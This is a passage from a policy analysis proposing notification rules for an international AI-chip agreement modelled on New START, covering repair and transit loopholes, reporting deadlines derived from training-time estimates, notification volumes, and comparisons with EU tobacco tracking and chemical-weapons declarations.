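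The system depends on NVIDIA, which could be a problem between rival states. China may not want an American company to decide which chips are genuine, and Chinese chip makers would need an equivalent system that Americans trusted. NVIDIA also collects the IP address and unique identity of GPUs that use its checking service. Nertney describes a way to check chips locally on isolated systems, but a local copy of the revocation list may be out of date.

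Larger units also have identities. NVIDIA's software can show the serial number of the chassis that holds a GPU, and NVIDIA says some of its switch trays leave the factory with their own signing keys. A company could therefore largely automate its list of which chips are in which server. A standard message form would have to specify one numbering for positions, because different software can number the same position differently. On the eight-GPU server that Lenovo describes, for example, the second socket is slot 24 in the server's management software and module 2 in NVIDIA's.

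### A faulty board moves to another site

Suppose a live server at Site A has eight chips, numbered 1 to 8, on Board 20, and chip 5 fails. On May 4, a crew replaces the whole board with a spare from the storeroom, Board 31, which carries chips 9 to 16. Board 20 goes to a repair center, where technicians replace chip 5 with a new one, chip 17. On June 3, a crew at Site B installs the repaired board in a server that had been standing empty in its rack.

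The company began with eight live chips and eight spares and now has 16 live chips and no spares. What its rival would learn depends on what counts as one unit.

| Unit | What the record shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Chips 9–16 go live at Site A; chips 1–4, 6–8 and 17 go live at Site B; chip 5 stays at the repair center | Nothing important, but the company has to track 17 identifiers |
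| Board | Board 31 goes from stored to live; Board 20 goes from live to repair, then live at Site B | The replacement of chip 5 |
| Server | The empty server at Site B goes live; nothing changes at Site A | The repair, and where Site B's chips came from |
| Rack | No change at either site | Everything, including the eight extra live chips |
| Site | Site A has eight fewer stored chips; Site B has eight more live ones | That these are two different sets of chips |

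If companies could report the largest unit that moved intact, the owner would report most of this as changes to two boards. The owner would still need one chip-level entry for the replacement of chip 5, because otherwise the database would still list that chip on Board 20.

Someone also has to account for chip 5 itself. If the maker keeps it, the maker should take over the duty to report and later declare the chip repaired or destroyed. Otherwise a technician could repair chip 5 and put it back into use without any record. NVIDIA requires DGX GB200 customers to get a return number for any part they send back and to use only replacements that it supplies. An owner could put the return number in the notification's reference field so that inspectors could compare the owner's account with the maker's.

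### How a repair status could hide a reserve

Chip owners would probably ask for chips under repair to be exempt from any limit, since a broken chip is no use to them. Suppose they get the exemption and a chip can keep its "under repair" status indefinitely. Each month, a company sends 100 eight-chip boards to its own repair center, of which 60 are faulty and 40 work. The center returns the 60 and keeps the 40. The company reports every movement on time, yet after two years the center holds 960 working boards, or 7,680 chips, that don't count toward any limit. A rival might have trouble telling this accumulation from ordinary failures.

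The chips could also be running at a repair center. The center legitimately needs powered racks to test its repairs, and 960 boards in test racks on a fast network would form a cluster.

New START's definition of a repair facility set no limit on how long a weapon could stay there, but a country had less to gain from calling a weapon under repair, because bombers under repair and empty launchers still counted toward the limit of 800. The negotiators did limit spare missiles to 30 days in transit per trip.

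A chip agreement could borrow from both rules. Chips under repair would count toward any limit on the total a company holds, and their repair status would lapse after a fixed period, after which any still at the repair center would count as stored. An honest company with a slow repair shop would lose little by this, and it could destroy chips that were not worth fixing. The agreement would also have to count chips in a repair center's test racks as live, beyond a small allowance for testing. Otherwise, a company could run a hidden cluster there until the repair status lapsed.

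## Setting the time limits

Under New START, governments could report most changes up to five days afterward. But they had to announce a solid-fueled missile's departure from its factory 48 hours ahead. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that this notice allowed the other side to confirm the exit by satellite. Satellite images would have shown little once the missile was inside a storage building.

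A chip agreement would probably need both kinds of deadline. The right one for a given change depends mainly on how much computing an owner could do before the other side heard about it.

### Notice before or after the event

Reporting a move afterward is easier for the sender, who by then knows which chips moved and when. A company that announced an installation for Tuesday would have to send a correction if late cables delayed it.

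But a deadline after the event gives the owner an excuse. Suppose inspectors find 10,000 chips running that the database lists as stored. The owner can reply that a crew connected them yesterday and that the notification isn't due until Friday. If the agreement required advance notice, the inspectors would have found a violation.

The United States and Russia could tolerate this gap because missiles go into silos slowly. If reloading 50 silos takes years, a five-day delay can't hide many reloads. Chips can go live much faster, and satellite images are little help in showing when they do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centers from satellite images and company statements, reports in *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* that two more buildings at OpenAI's Texas site looked complete from above in March 2026. Epoch did not count them as running until May, partly because Oracle, which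 owns the chips, had posted a lower figure for working capacity in April. Epoch had to estimate a date for the last two buildings from how long an earlier one had taken.

Advance notice that chips are going live would therefore be most useful to inspectors, who could visit the hall or set up monitoring before the chips did any work.

### How long a forbidden computation takes

A deadline is too long if a forbidden computation can finish before the notification is due. The time a computation takes is

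t = C / (N × p × u)

where C is the size of the computation in operations, N is the number of chips, p is the peak number of operations each chip can do per second, and u is the fraction of that peak the chips achieve. They never reach the full peak, partly because they spend time waiting for data from one another.

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. A company has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and runs them at 40 percent of that peak. Together they do 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and reach the limit in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A five-day notification deadline would leave the other side more than three weeks to respond. With one million chips, the company would reach the limit in about 2.9 days, before the notification is due.

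Newer chips shorten these times. NVIDIA lists its Rubin GPU at 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 17.5 × 10¹⁵ when training with less precise 8-bit ones. It also gives 40,000 Rubin GPUs as the number for a 100-megawatt site. The Abilene site has 824 megawatts for computing hardware, so it could run about 330,000 of them, although it actually uses older chips. NVIDIA is also helping to launch a Japanese site with 27,500. At 40 percent of peak, the times for 10²⁶ operations would be:

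| Cluster | Chips | Peak operations per second, per chip | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller example | 100,000 | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 29 days |
| Larger example | 1,000,000 | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 2.9 days |
| Abilene with Rubin GPUs, 16-bit | 330,000 | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 2.2 days |
| Abilene with Rubin GPUs, 8-bit | 330,000 | 17.5 × 10¹⁵ | 12 hours |
| Japanese site, 8-bit | 27,500 | 17.5 × 10¹⁵ | 6 days |

An agreement would have to specify whether an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one. The 8-bit times may also be too short, because faster chips can spend more time waiting for data.

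The chips installed at Abilene could finish the run in about 34 hours, well before a five-day deadline. Epoch AI puts the site at 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.02 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations per second. In September 2025, with one building in operation, the run would have taken 11.5 days. It would have taken 5.7 days with two buildings in December, and 2.9 days with four the following May. If governments had agreed to a five-day deadline at the end of 2025, it would have been longer than the run within six months.

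Even a 24-hour exemption, like New START's for bomber visits, could be too long. The largest site on Epoch AI's list, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1,475,000 H100-equivalents and could finish the run in about a day. Companies should have to report any chip that goes live, even if it returns to storage the next day.

These are estimates of what whole sites could do. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) says its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80 percent of the time, and that a site may run many jobs at once. Even with an error of that size, a five-day deadline would be too long for Abilene, because the run would take less than three days with half the estimated computing power.

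N should include only chips whose use the other side cannot yet monitor. A company with a million declared live chips could start a forbidden run without moving any of them. No deadline for reporting movements would prevent that, so governments would have to monitor what those chips were doing. N should also include chips at different sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips in separate places could carry out a large training run together. It also expects algorithms to become more efficient, which would let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Governments might then have to lower C, and every time in the table would fall in proportion.

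### Slow steps that give a warning anyway

Building a large cluster takes much longer than the computation. According to Lovely's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (2026), the shell of a data center takes 18 to 24 months to build in most American markets, and the average wait for power is four years. Some companies are much faster. At Abilene, the first building was operating about 16 months after land clearing began. Colossus 2 took under eight months, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. It began next to an existing building, and gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi supplied its power.

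Much of this work is visible from above. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* points out that data centers' huge chillers are hard to hide. A rival would probably know about a new site months before it opened, whatever the notification rules.

The remaining steps are delivery, installation and testing, and they are getting shorter. Oracle delivered the first racks to Abilene in June 2025, and the first building was running by late September. Epoch considers three months long enough to install the building's roughly 50,000 chips. At that rate, about 550 chips a day, a five-day deadline would leave roughly 2,800 chips unreported at a time. Those chips would need nearly seven months to do 10²⁶ operations. At xAI's first Colossus site, in 2024, NVIDIA reported that training started 19 days after the first rack arrived. Microsoft told investors in July 2026 that it had nearly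 halved the time from delivery to operation for new GPUs in its largest regions in a year.

Testing isn't much of a barrier either. In Oracle's *ORCL Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, Larry Ellison said a customer had accepted a giant data hall in one week, a step that could have taken a couple of months. Mentat's *Six hours off the truck* (2026) describes a Rubin rack that passed its first diagnostics about six and a half hours after delivery to the cloud company CoreWeave. The rack was also supposed to undergo a 147-hour stress test before doing customers' work, but CoreWeave (2026) announced that it was "fully validated and operational" on June 1, the day after it arrived, by Mentat's account. If a company can call a rack operational before the long test could have finished, a government in a hurry could presumably skip the test.

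The slow steps therefore give good warning of a new site, but much less warning when chips are going into a hall that already has power and cooling. They give almost no warning if the chips are already in their racks and only need a power connection.

Rented chips can change users even faster. Oracle can transfer a machine to another customer in less than an hour, according to CRN Asia's *Oracle Q2 earnings*, though a large model developer might take two or three days to start using new capacity.

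### Which changes need advance notice

The most important change to announce in advance is an increase in the number of live chips. Seven days' notice would be reasonable. Forty-eight hours is enough to point a satellite at a factory, but inspectors have to travel and may need to install equipment.

Companies would object to leaving expensive chips idle for a week. Epoch estimates that one Abilene building cost $3.9 billion. If it lasts five years, each idle week costs about $15 million. But a company could avoid most of this cost by sending the notice before the chips arrived. Oracle's chief executive, Safra Catz, said on the same earnings call that the company installs equipment as soon as it takes possession of a hall, and that it has a good view of what is coming. Such a company should usually know a week ahead when it will connect a rack.

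The notice should expire if the chips have not gone live within 30 days of the announced date. Otherwise a company could announce every chip in its warehouse and then connect them whenever it liked.

Governments might want to exempt small batches and let companies report them within five days. If the other side then needed 25 days to investigate and respond, the exempt chips should take at least 30 days to finish a forbidden run. For a limit of 10²⁶ 8-bit operations, the exemption could cover at most about 49,000 H100-equivalents, or 5,500 Rubin GPUs. To stop a country from splitting a large batch into small ones, this cap would have to apply to all the exempt chips it brought into use in any 30-day period.

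At the current pace of building, this exemption would be of little use to the United States, though a smaller country might never exceed the monthly allowance. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records about 724,000 H100-equivalents of new capacity at just five American sites between October 19 and November 5, 2026, which is about 15 times the allowance for a full month.

These deadlines are suggestions based on the treaty and on the calculation above:

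| Change | When to report it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Chips leave the factory | 48 hours before | Inspectors can read the identifiers before the batch splits up |
| Stored or unpowered chips go live and raise the live total | 7 days before | Monitoring can start before the chips do any work |
| A large rental begins | Before the customer gets access | The handover can take less than an hour |
| Conversion or destruction | 30 days before, and within 5 days of completion | Inspectors can attend, and the work is rarely urgent |
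| A spare replaces a failed chip | Within 5 days | The live total stays the same |
| Chips go into storage, repair or an unpowered rack | Within 5 days | The owner gains no working capacity |
| Chips leave or reach a declared site | Within 5 days | They can't compute on the way, if they are really in transit |
| Live chips change servers within a site | In the six-month update | Neither their status nor their site changes |

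For destroyed chips, governments could also borrow the treaty's rule that the pieces of an eliminated bomber had to stay visible to satellites for 60 days. An owner would keep the shredded chips for the same period, so that an inspector who missed the shredding could still examine the remains.

### Maximum stays in transit and repair

Chips that never arrive could be running in a secret data center. New START allowed a spare missile at most 30 days in transit, and the formula shows how large a chip shipment could be before that limit became unsafe. If 5,500 Rubin GPUs started computing on the day they left the warehouse, they would finish the forbidden run in 30 days. A shipment of 27,500, the number planned for the Japanese site, would finish it in six. Delivery and installation would delay the cheater, but a government setting a safe limit shouldn't rely on that.

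Large shipments would need a shorter limit or additional checks, such as seals on the containers. The simplest arrangement might be to keep the 30-day limit and cap how much computing power a country could have in transit at one time without such checks. On arrival, the recipient should have to confirm the chips' identifiers before the chips could leave again. Otherwise, an owner could report one trip after another and restart the 30 days each time.

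Customs delays outside the owner's control would sometimes push a shipment past the limit. New START's negotiators had less reason to worry about this, because most missiles moved within their owner's territory and under its control. Suppose customs officers hold 3,000 chips on the 25th day of a journey. Before the 30th day, the owner should have to report where the chips are and why, and the government holding them should confirm the report. The chips would then count as stored at the customs warehouse, where inspectors could visit them. An owner who sent no report would be in violation on day 31.

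Repairs need no extension of this kind. If the repair status lapsed after 60 days, a chip waiting for a scarce part would count as stored until the part arrived. The company could still repair it, and would give the usual notice before putting it back into use. With this limit, the company in the earlier example, which kept back 40 working eight-chip boards a month, could have at most about 640 of those chips under the repair label at any time. The 60 days should run from the chip's removal from live service and start again only after it has gone back into use. Otherwise, the company could restart the 60 days by sending boards from one repair center to another.

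## How many notifications AI chips would generate

The United States and Russia together sent about 2,100 notifications a year under New START. A single company with a million AI chips would have to report about 1.7 million events a year if it reported each chip separately. Most of those events would involve new chips rather than broken ones, because companies are adding chips quickly.

### How many chips there are

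Estimates of the world's stock of AI chips measure computing power, not the number of physical chips. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the stock above 15 million H100-equivalents. Josh You (2026), in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, put it at about 20 million in May. By January, the H100 itself accounted for less than a tenth of NVIDIA's AI revenue and the newer B300 for most of it, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

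The stock of AI computing power is growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data. At that rate, about 70 percent of today's computing power arrived within the past year. New chips are a smaller share of the physical count because each one is more powerful. For example, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* rates Google's TPUv7 at about 2.3 H100-equivalents. If the past year's chips average 2.3 H100-equivalents and older ones average 1, the May total comes to about 12 million chips, half of them less than a year old.

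Those averages are guesses, and the high end of most of Epoch AI's own estimates is about twice the low end. The May figure is also out of date. If growth continued at the same rate, the stock reached about 38 million H100-equivalents by early December 2026.

Epoch AI tries to count chips that are delivered and ready to install, whether or not anyone has switched them on. Its totals therefore can't show how many chips are switched on, which governments would learn from notifications.

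### How often chips need repair

Published figures mostly describe interrupted training runs, not chips sent for repair. One well-documented case is Meta's training of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) gives 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Faults in GPUs and the links between them caused 30 percent of these, and faults in the GPUs' memory another 17 percent. That makes about 197 chip faults, or

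197 × (365 / 54) / 16,384 ≈ 8 percent of the chips a year.

The share of chips that crews removed was probably different. It could be lower, because operators can clear some faults by resetting the chip, or higher, because the count leaves out any faulty chips technicians found that had not stopped a training run.

The rate also depends on which failures count. *AIReSim* (2026) gives 466 failures for the same run, perhaps because it includes planned stops, and attributes 78 percent of them to hardware. That would be an annual rate of 15 percent, but some of those repairs would have involved parts such as cables or power supplies and could have been done without moving the chips. Counting all 419 unexpected interruptions, including software and network problems, gives 17 percent. That rate matches an estimate in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have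 a failure about every 30 minutes.

IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, and many of the failures needed vendor repair, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). If those are percentages of eight-chip servers, and each failure involves one chip, the rate per chip is 3 to 7.5 percent a year, close to Meta's. If they are percentages of chips, the annual rate per chip is 24 to 60 percent.

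New clusters can be much less reliable than established ones. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) says that the language model's developers cut their daily hardware failure rate from an initial 2 percent to 0.1 percent by dealing with recurring faults. A company that doubles its fleet in a year would probably have more repairs than one with the same number of older, well-tested machines.

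A rate of 5 percent a year is a reasonable working assumption for established clusters, with 8 percent as a higher case. Inspectors could also use such a rate to judge a company's declarations. If 8 percent of chips went for repair each year and each stayed for 60 days, about 1.3 percent of the fleet would be under repair at any given time. The company in the first example, with 5,000 of its 100,000 chips awaiting repair, would have 5 percent of its fleet under repair, almost four times the expected share.

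A company with a slow supplier could have a large repair backlog without hiding anything. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a platform running training jobs on roughly 1,700 to 2,100 AI chips, where the time to repair a server depended mainly on outside firms' servicing schedules.

### A company with a million chips

The number of reportable events in a year is

E = (A × a) + (F × r × s) + M + D

where A is the number of new chips and a is the number of reports each one needs before it is live. F is the number of chips in the fleet, r is the fraction that go for repair in a year, and s is the number of reports per repair. M is the number of reports about moves between sites, and D the number about chips that the owner converts or destroys.

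Suppose a company has one million chips, half of which arrived in the past year. Each new chip needs three reports: when it leaves the factory, when it reaches the company's site, and when it enters service. Each repair needs four: when the failed chip comes out of its server, when a spare goes in, when the failed chip reaches a repair center, and when it returns to the storeroom.

| Source of events | Calculation | Events a year |
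|---|---|---|
| New chips | 500,000 × 3 | 1,500,000 |
| Repairs | 1,000,000 × 5% × 4 | 200,000 |
| Total | | 1,700,000 |

This is about 800 times all of New START's traffic. Uncertainty about the repair rate makes little difference, since the total would be 1.82 million at 8 percent and 2.1 million at 15 percent. The pace of buying matters much more. If the company bought only 100,000 chips in a year, the total would fall to 500,000.

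The figure of 200,000 repair events is based on crews replacing one chip at a time. If they replaced a whole eight-chip board for each fault, every repair would move eight chips out and eight in, and the number of events would rise to 1.6 million. If the company could report each board as one item, the number would fall back to 200,000.

The table leaves out retirements and moves between sites. If the company moved 50,000 chips to other sites and sent three reports on each, that would add 150,000 events. Retirements are rare for now because most chips are new. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals and expects that doing so would make only a small difference. But the 500,000 chips that arrived this year will eventually wear out or become obsolete. If the company destroys them all five years from now and sends one report before and one after destroying each chip, that will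 add a million events in a single year.

At 1.7 events per chip per year, the world's estimated 12 million chips in May 2026 would have generated about 20 million events a year. The total would be higher now.

### Fewer and larger messages

A company could report many events in one message. Each entry in New START's change-of-data message could cover up to 999 items. If every message held one full entry, 1.7 million events would fit into about 1,700 messages, fewer than the two countries sent each year. Real entries would be smaller, because each New START entry covered only one kind of change at one place.

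The next table shows what different rules would mean for the million-chip company, assuming that it has 20 sites.

| Rule | Messages a year | What the other side loses |
|---|---|---|
| A message for every event | 1,700,000 | Nothing |
| New chips by 72-chip rack, repairs by chip | About 221,000 | Nothing, if the database lists the chips in each rack |
| One list per site per day | At most 7,300 | The order of events within a day |
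| One list per site every five days | At most 1,460 | Up to five days' warning |
| Only moves of a full rack or more | About 21,000 | All repairs and all smaller moves |

Reporting new chips by rack would cut 1.5 million reports to about 21,000, which the company could prepare from the maker's packing lists. It would not reduce the number of repair reports, because repairs take place inside the rack, so their share of all reports would rise from about an eighth to nine-tenths.

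Daily lists are the best of these options. The company would still have to supply 1.7 million lines of data a year, but at 500 characters a line, they would take up less than a gigabyte. A list every five days would be acceptable for chips that go into storage or repair, but too slow for chips going live, which need seven days' advance notice under the deadlines proposed earlier. The company could include those chips in the daily list for the day it announces them.

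A threshold is riskier. If a site had to report only on days when it moved at least 72 chips, the company could move 71 a day at each of its 20 sites. In a year it could move 518,300 chips, more than half its fleet, without sending any notifications. Lowering the threshold to ten chips would cut this to 65,700. If each of those chips were worth 2.3 H100-equivalents, they could still finish a run of 10²⁶ 8-bit operations in about ten days.

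Governments could close most of this gap by counting the exempt moves together. For example, a company could leave small moves unreported until they totaled 1,000 chips since its last message, when it would have to list them all. A small laboratory would not have to report each failed chip separately, but a large company would reach the limit within days or weeks and might as well send daily lists.

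Other reporting systems make similar compromises. States with nuclear safeguards agreements report changes in their stocks of nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency in batches, within 30 days after the end of the month in which the change happened. A change can therefore go unreported for about two months, which would be much too long for chips. American drug companies pass tracking data to each other when they sell prescription medicines, and regulators can ask for it during an investigation. A chip agreement could likewise have companies send daily totals and keep the chip identifiers in their own records. That would reduce the traffic further, but a dishonest owner would have time to alter the records before anyone asked to see them.

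### Tracking cigarettes in the European Union

The European Union's tobacco tracking system is much larger than any system chips would require. Every pack of cigarettes has a unique identifier, and companies report its movements from the factory to the last business before the shop. Since it began in May 2019, the system has stored data on more than 107 billion packs, a million businesses and 1.5 million facilities, according to the European Commission's *Outcome on the implementation of the 2nd Action Plan* (2024).

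Joossens and Roman (2025) estimate in *Do almost 200 billion unique identifiers on tobacco products facilitate investigations* that the total would reach 180 to 200 billion identifiers by the end of 2025. That is nearly 30 billion a year, so the system takes in as many new packs in about six hours as there would be chip events worldwide in a year. Companies generally have one day to report an event, while New START allows five. They can scan a case or pallet instead of every pack, as long as the system can still trace each pack inside.

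In January 2020, eight months after the launch, use of the system was settling down enough for European Commission officials to start identifying trends and possible anomalies, according to the Commission's *Summary Record* (2020). They also presented statistics on the system's warning messages and invited member states to use the data in their enforcement work. A chip regime might need a similar period before unusual patterns in its reports were meaningful.

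The European Commission later had to change the rules because they didn't cover some cases well. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/448* (2023) deals with lost identifiers, stolen goods that turn up again, and computer failures. The same problems could arise with chips. For instance, if police recover a stolen server after its owner has reported it missing, there must be a way to add its chips back to the database.

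The same regulation changed the definition of a cigarette-making machine. Manufacturers assemble these machines in different configurations and reported poor information about them. The Commission added a definition of a "machine part" and required parts to have identifiers too. Governments would similarly have to choose between servers and individual chips as the unit to report, and the tobacco case suggests that they should decide before the first report.

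There is no good figure for what the system costs. The European Commission's *Evaluation of the Tobacco Products Directive* (2026) found the industry's data too limited and inconsistent for a reliable estimate. More than 40 percent of the businesses consulted were concerned about the cost of the labeling, packaging and traceability rules. Twelve member states reported spending an average of €730,000 a year each, and employing about 29 full-time staff, on all of their tobacco rules, of which tracking is only a part.

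The European Commission also found that the tracking system takes a lot of resources to run. Its staff have to check that the firms issuing identifiers and storing data are independent, approve new storage providers and supervise the contractor that runs the central database. This work depends more on the number of firms than on the number of packs, so a chip regime could need a substantial office even with far fewer events.

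### Messages, definitions and trust

Sending the messages is probably the easiest part. Data-center operators already use software to monitor their machines, because a single failed chip can stop a large training run. The BlueLM developers, for example, use an automated system to monitor each server's health during training. Similar software could prepare much of a daily list.

But operators keep these records to find faults, not to account for chips. ByteDance's fault categories include "GPU card dropout," in which a GPU becomes disconnected from its host computer, though the chip may still be in its socket. A reporting program that relied only on what the computer could detect might report that the chip had left the server, then report its return after a restart. Companies would have to check the software's readings against a technician's record of the work before sending a notification.

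They would also have to agree on terms. *From Detection to Recovery* describes a cluster of 504 GPUs whose operators identify faults from error codes that the NVIDIA driver records. ByteDance's Minder system classifies faults from measurements of the whole system. To compare the two, the researchers had to convert their own codes into Minder's categories. Two companies could likewise apply the label "under repair" at different moments, one when software detects a fault and the other when a technician removes the chip. The rule suggested earlier, that repair status begins only when the chip is removed, would prevent this.

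Making sure the data are true is harder, and the tobacco system has had mixed results. Joossens and Roman, who work for an anti-smoking group, complained that after six years there was still no report on its effectiveness, and that nobody outside knew whether investigators were using the data. The European Commission's evaluation later concluded that tracking probably helped to maintain a long decline in illicit trade. But Ward points out in *ITSA Calls for Reform as EU Reviews Tobacco Traceability System* that the same evaluation found no significant change in the trend after 2019. That makes it hard to know how much of the decline to credit to tracking.

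One reason is that criminals can stay outside the system. The European Court of Auditors' *Combating the illicit trade in tobacco in the EU* (2026) found that illicit production had grown, with illegal factories in almost all member states. One in Belgium, disguised as a lawful business, ran four production lines day and night. The EU-wide tracking rules don't cover raw tobacco. The auditors also found no reliable estimate of the illicit market's size, so officials can't say what share of cigarettes the tracking system misses.

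Chips are easier to track than cigarettes for two reasons. Very few plants can make advanced AI chips, so a secret factory is much less likely. A running chip can also prove its identity electronically, whereas counterfeiters have put working QR codes on fake cigarette packs, according to a study for Philip Morris that Ward cites.

Neither advantage helps much if an owner lies about a genuine chip, for instance by reporting it as stored when it is running. The tobacco system has a similar weakness. A trade association for tax-stamp and tracking firms, which has a commercial interest in changing the system, argues that it relies too heavily on companies in the supply chain to report accurately. A chip regime that took its data directly from chip owners would have the same problem, however few messages they had to send.

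## Collecting reports from companies and passing them between states

The missiles, launchers and bombers that New START limited belonged to two governments, so an error in a notification was a government's mistake about its own property.

Most AI chips belong to companies. The owner may be a leasing firm whose staff have never seen them. A second firm may run the building, a customer on another continent may use the chips, and the maker may take them back when they break. Governments own some chips, such as those in national laboratories, and could report them much as they reported missiles. For the rest, a government would need a law requiring companies to report and an office to collect the reports.

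Chemical companies already report to governments in this way. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, governments collect declarations from companies that handle certain chemicals and pass them to the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. In the United States, the Commerce Department collects the declarations, and the government can fine a company that willfully fails to file. Most declarations are annual, which would be far too slow for chips, but American firms have reported to their own government for decades so that foreign governments can check on them.

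### From the company to the foreign government

A chip regime could use the links below. They are a suggestion based on the treaty and on the deadlines proposed earlier.

| Link | What the sender reports | Who is liable for an error |
|---|---|---|
| Maker to the authority in its home country | Identifiers of chips about to leave the factory, and the buyer | The maker |
| Operator to the authority in the country where the chips are | A daily list of changes, and advance notice of chips going live | The operator, even if a contractor did the work |
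| Repairer to the authority in the country where it does repairs | Arrival, return or destruction of each chip | The sender until the repairer confirms arrival, then the repairer |
| Customer to operator | Its name, and the home country of its ultimate parent company | The customer if it lies; the operator if it fails to check |
| National authority to other states | Notifications in the agreed format | The state |

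The operator should report instead of the owner because the operator's technicians handle the chips. It should be liable for a wrong report even if the error was unintentional, though governments could reserve the heaviest fines for lies. If faulty monitoring software caused the error, the operator could try to recover the fine from the supplier, but the authority would still deal with only one company. An operator knows much less about who owns its customers, so it should be liable for errors about ownership only if it failed to make reasonable inquiries.

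The maker is harder to identify. NVIDIA designs its chips in the United States, but TSMC fabricates most of them in Taiwan, and other firms build them into servers. TSMC knows best when chips leave its factories. But China claims Taiwan as its own territory and would probably refuse to sign an agreement that gave Taiwan a national authority. The simplest solution may be for the designer to report to its home country, using the factory's shipping records.

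Makers' reports would provide a check that New START mostly lacked. Each country built and kept its own missiles, so there was no second set of records showing where they went. If an American maker reports shipping 5,000 chips to Brazil and Brazil reports receiving 4,000, the two governments' records differ and someone has to explain why. This check doesn't help with Chinese chips in Chinese data centers, or American chips in American ones, because the maker and the operator answer to the same government.

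A foreign government usually can't fine another country's data-center operator, so it has to hold the other state responsible. That could be harsh if one warehouse clerk's carelessness could put the country in violation. A fairer rule would make the state liable for passing on reports correctly and on time, and for investigating and correcting companies' mistakes once it knew of them. A government that let a company file false lists month after month would then be in violation.

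The deadlines would have to include the time that reports spend inside the country. Suppose an operator sends a failed board away on May 4. Under the five-day rule, the national authority must notify other governments by May 9. If the operator files its daily list on May 5, the authority has four days to query mistakes and forward the report. For 20,000 chips due to begin operating on June 3, other governments need notice by May 27, so the operator might have to tell its authority by May 25. A slow authority should get no extra time, just as New START counted the five days from the event, however long the armed forces took to report it.

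Two countries need only one line between their centers, but 20 countries exchanging notifications directly would need 190. A larger agreement would probably need a common registry, so that each country could send each notification once.

### A chip with ties to three countries

Suppose an American leasing company owns 20,000 chips in Malaysia. A Malaysian firm operates the site and rents all the chips to a developer in Japan.

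If an American company leased chips to an operator in Malaysia, New START's approach would have the United States report the chips' movements, as it reported its own bombers even when they visited other countries. That worked for bombers because American crews flew them, but the leasing company would learn that a chip had moved only if the Malaysian operator told it. Malaysia's authority could visit the site and demand its records, so Malaysia should send the notifications, with a copy to the United States.

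Japan would have no movements to report. Before the developer got access to the chips, the operator would report the rental to Malaysia, naming the customer and its parent company. Malaysia would then notify the other members, and Japan could confirm that the developer existed and was who it said it was.

If a failed board went from Malaysia to a repair center in Mexico, Malaysia would report the departure and Mexico the arrival. The board's chips should count toward Malaysia's total until Mexico confirmed receiving them. Otherwise, each country could claim that the other was responsible for a missing shipment.

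Governments would also have to decide whose limit the chips count toward. New START's database listed two places for each bomber, but only one of them counted. A chip's entry could list its site, owner and main customer, with one of the three determining which country's limit it counts toward.

Counting chips by site is the best choice if governments are worried about a country breaking out of the agreement, because Malaysia could seize the chips in a crisis and Japan could not. But Malaysia would then use up its allowance on computing for foreigners, and might demand a larger one or turn investors away. Counting by site would also let a Japanese developer use 20,000 chips without adding any to Japan's total. If an agreement limited developers as well as countries, governments could use the rental records to apply the limits on developers.

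None of this works if Malaysia hasn't joined the agreement. The United States would then have to get the information through the leasing company, for example by making reports a condition of exporting the chips. The leasing company could put the same duty in its contract with the operator. If the operator stopped reporting, the United States would at least know which chips it could no longer account for.

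### What researchers have proposed

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a directory of chip owners, which governments could build by following chips from the few factories able to make them. Inspectors could use the directory to find chips to examine, and the chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training. The directory would need a new entry when someone makes or sells a chip, but not when its owner moves it from a storeroom to a rack, which is the change that matters most under a limit on live chips.

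In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Mauricio Baker (2023) recommended that governments build a partial verification system early, with legal powers to close its gaps quickly if they later wanted an agreement. National reporting would suit that approach because a government can collect reports from its own companies before agreeing to share them with anyone.

Later work has concentrated on how states would check each other. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concluded that states could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative new technology. The 2025 report by Baker, Kulp and colleagues includes whistleblower programs, which would be useful here because several employees would usually have to cooperate to falsify a daily list.

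The draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues goes furthest toward a registry. Governments would declare the facilities holding their larger groups of chips, and a joint technical body would do the monitoring and tracking. New START, by contrast, had no international staff and relied on the two governments to notify each other. A joint body could receive reports from many countries and compare them, but the members would have to trust it with information about all of their largest data centers.

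### What American export law requires

Export licensing is the closest thing to these reports in current U.S. law. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs it, mainly to keep advanced chips from China's military and AI developers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Chips going to companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt, provided that they are reported. The exporter, reexporter or transferor must make the report, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This means that whoever ships the chips or hands them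 over has to report, but the technicians who later install them do not.

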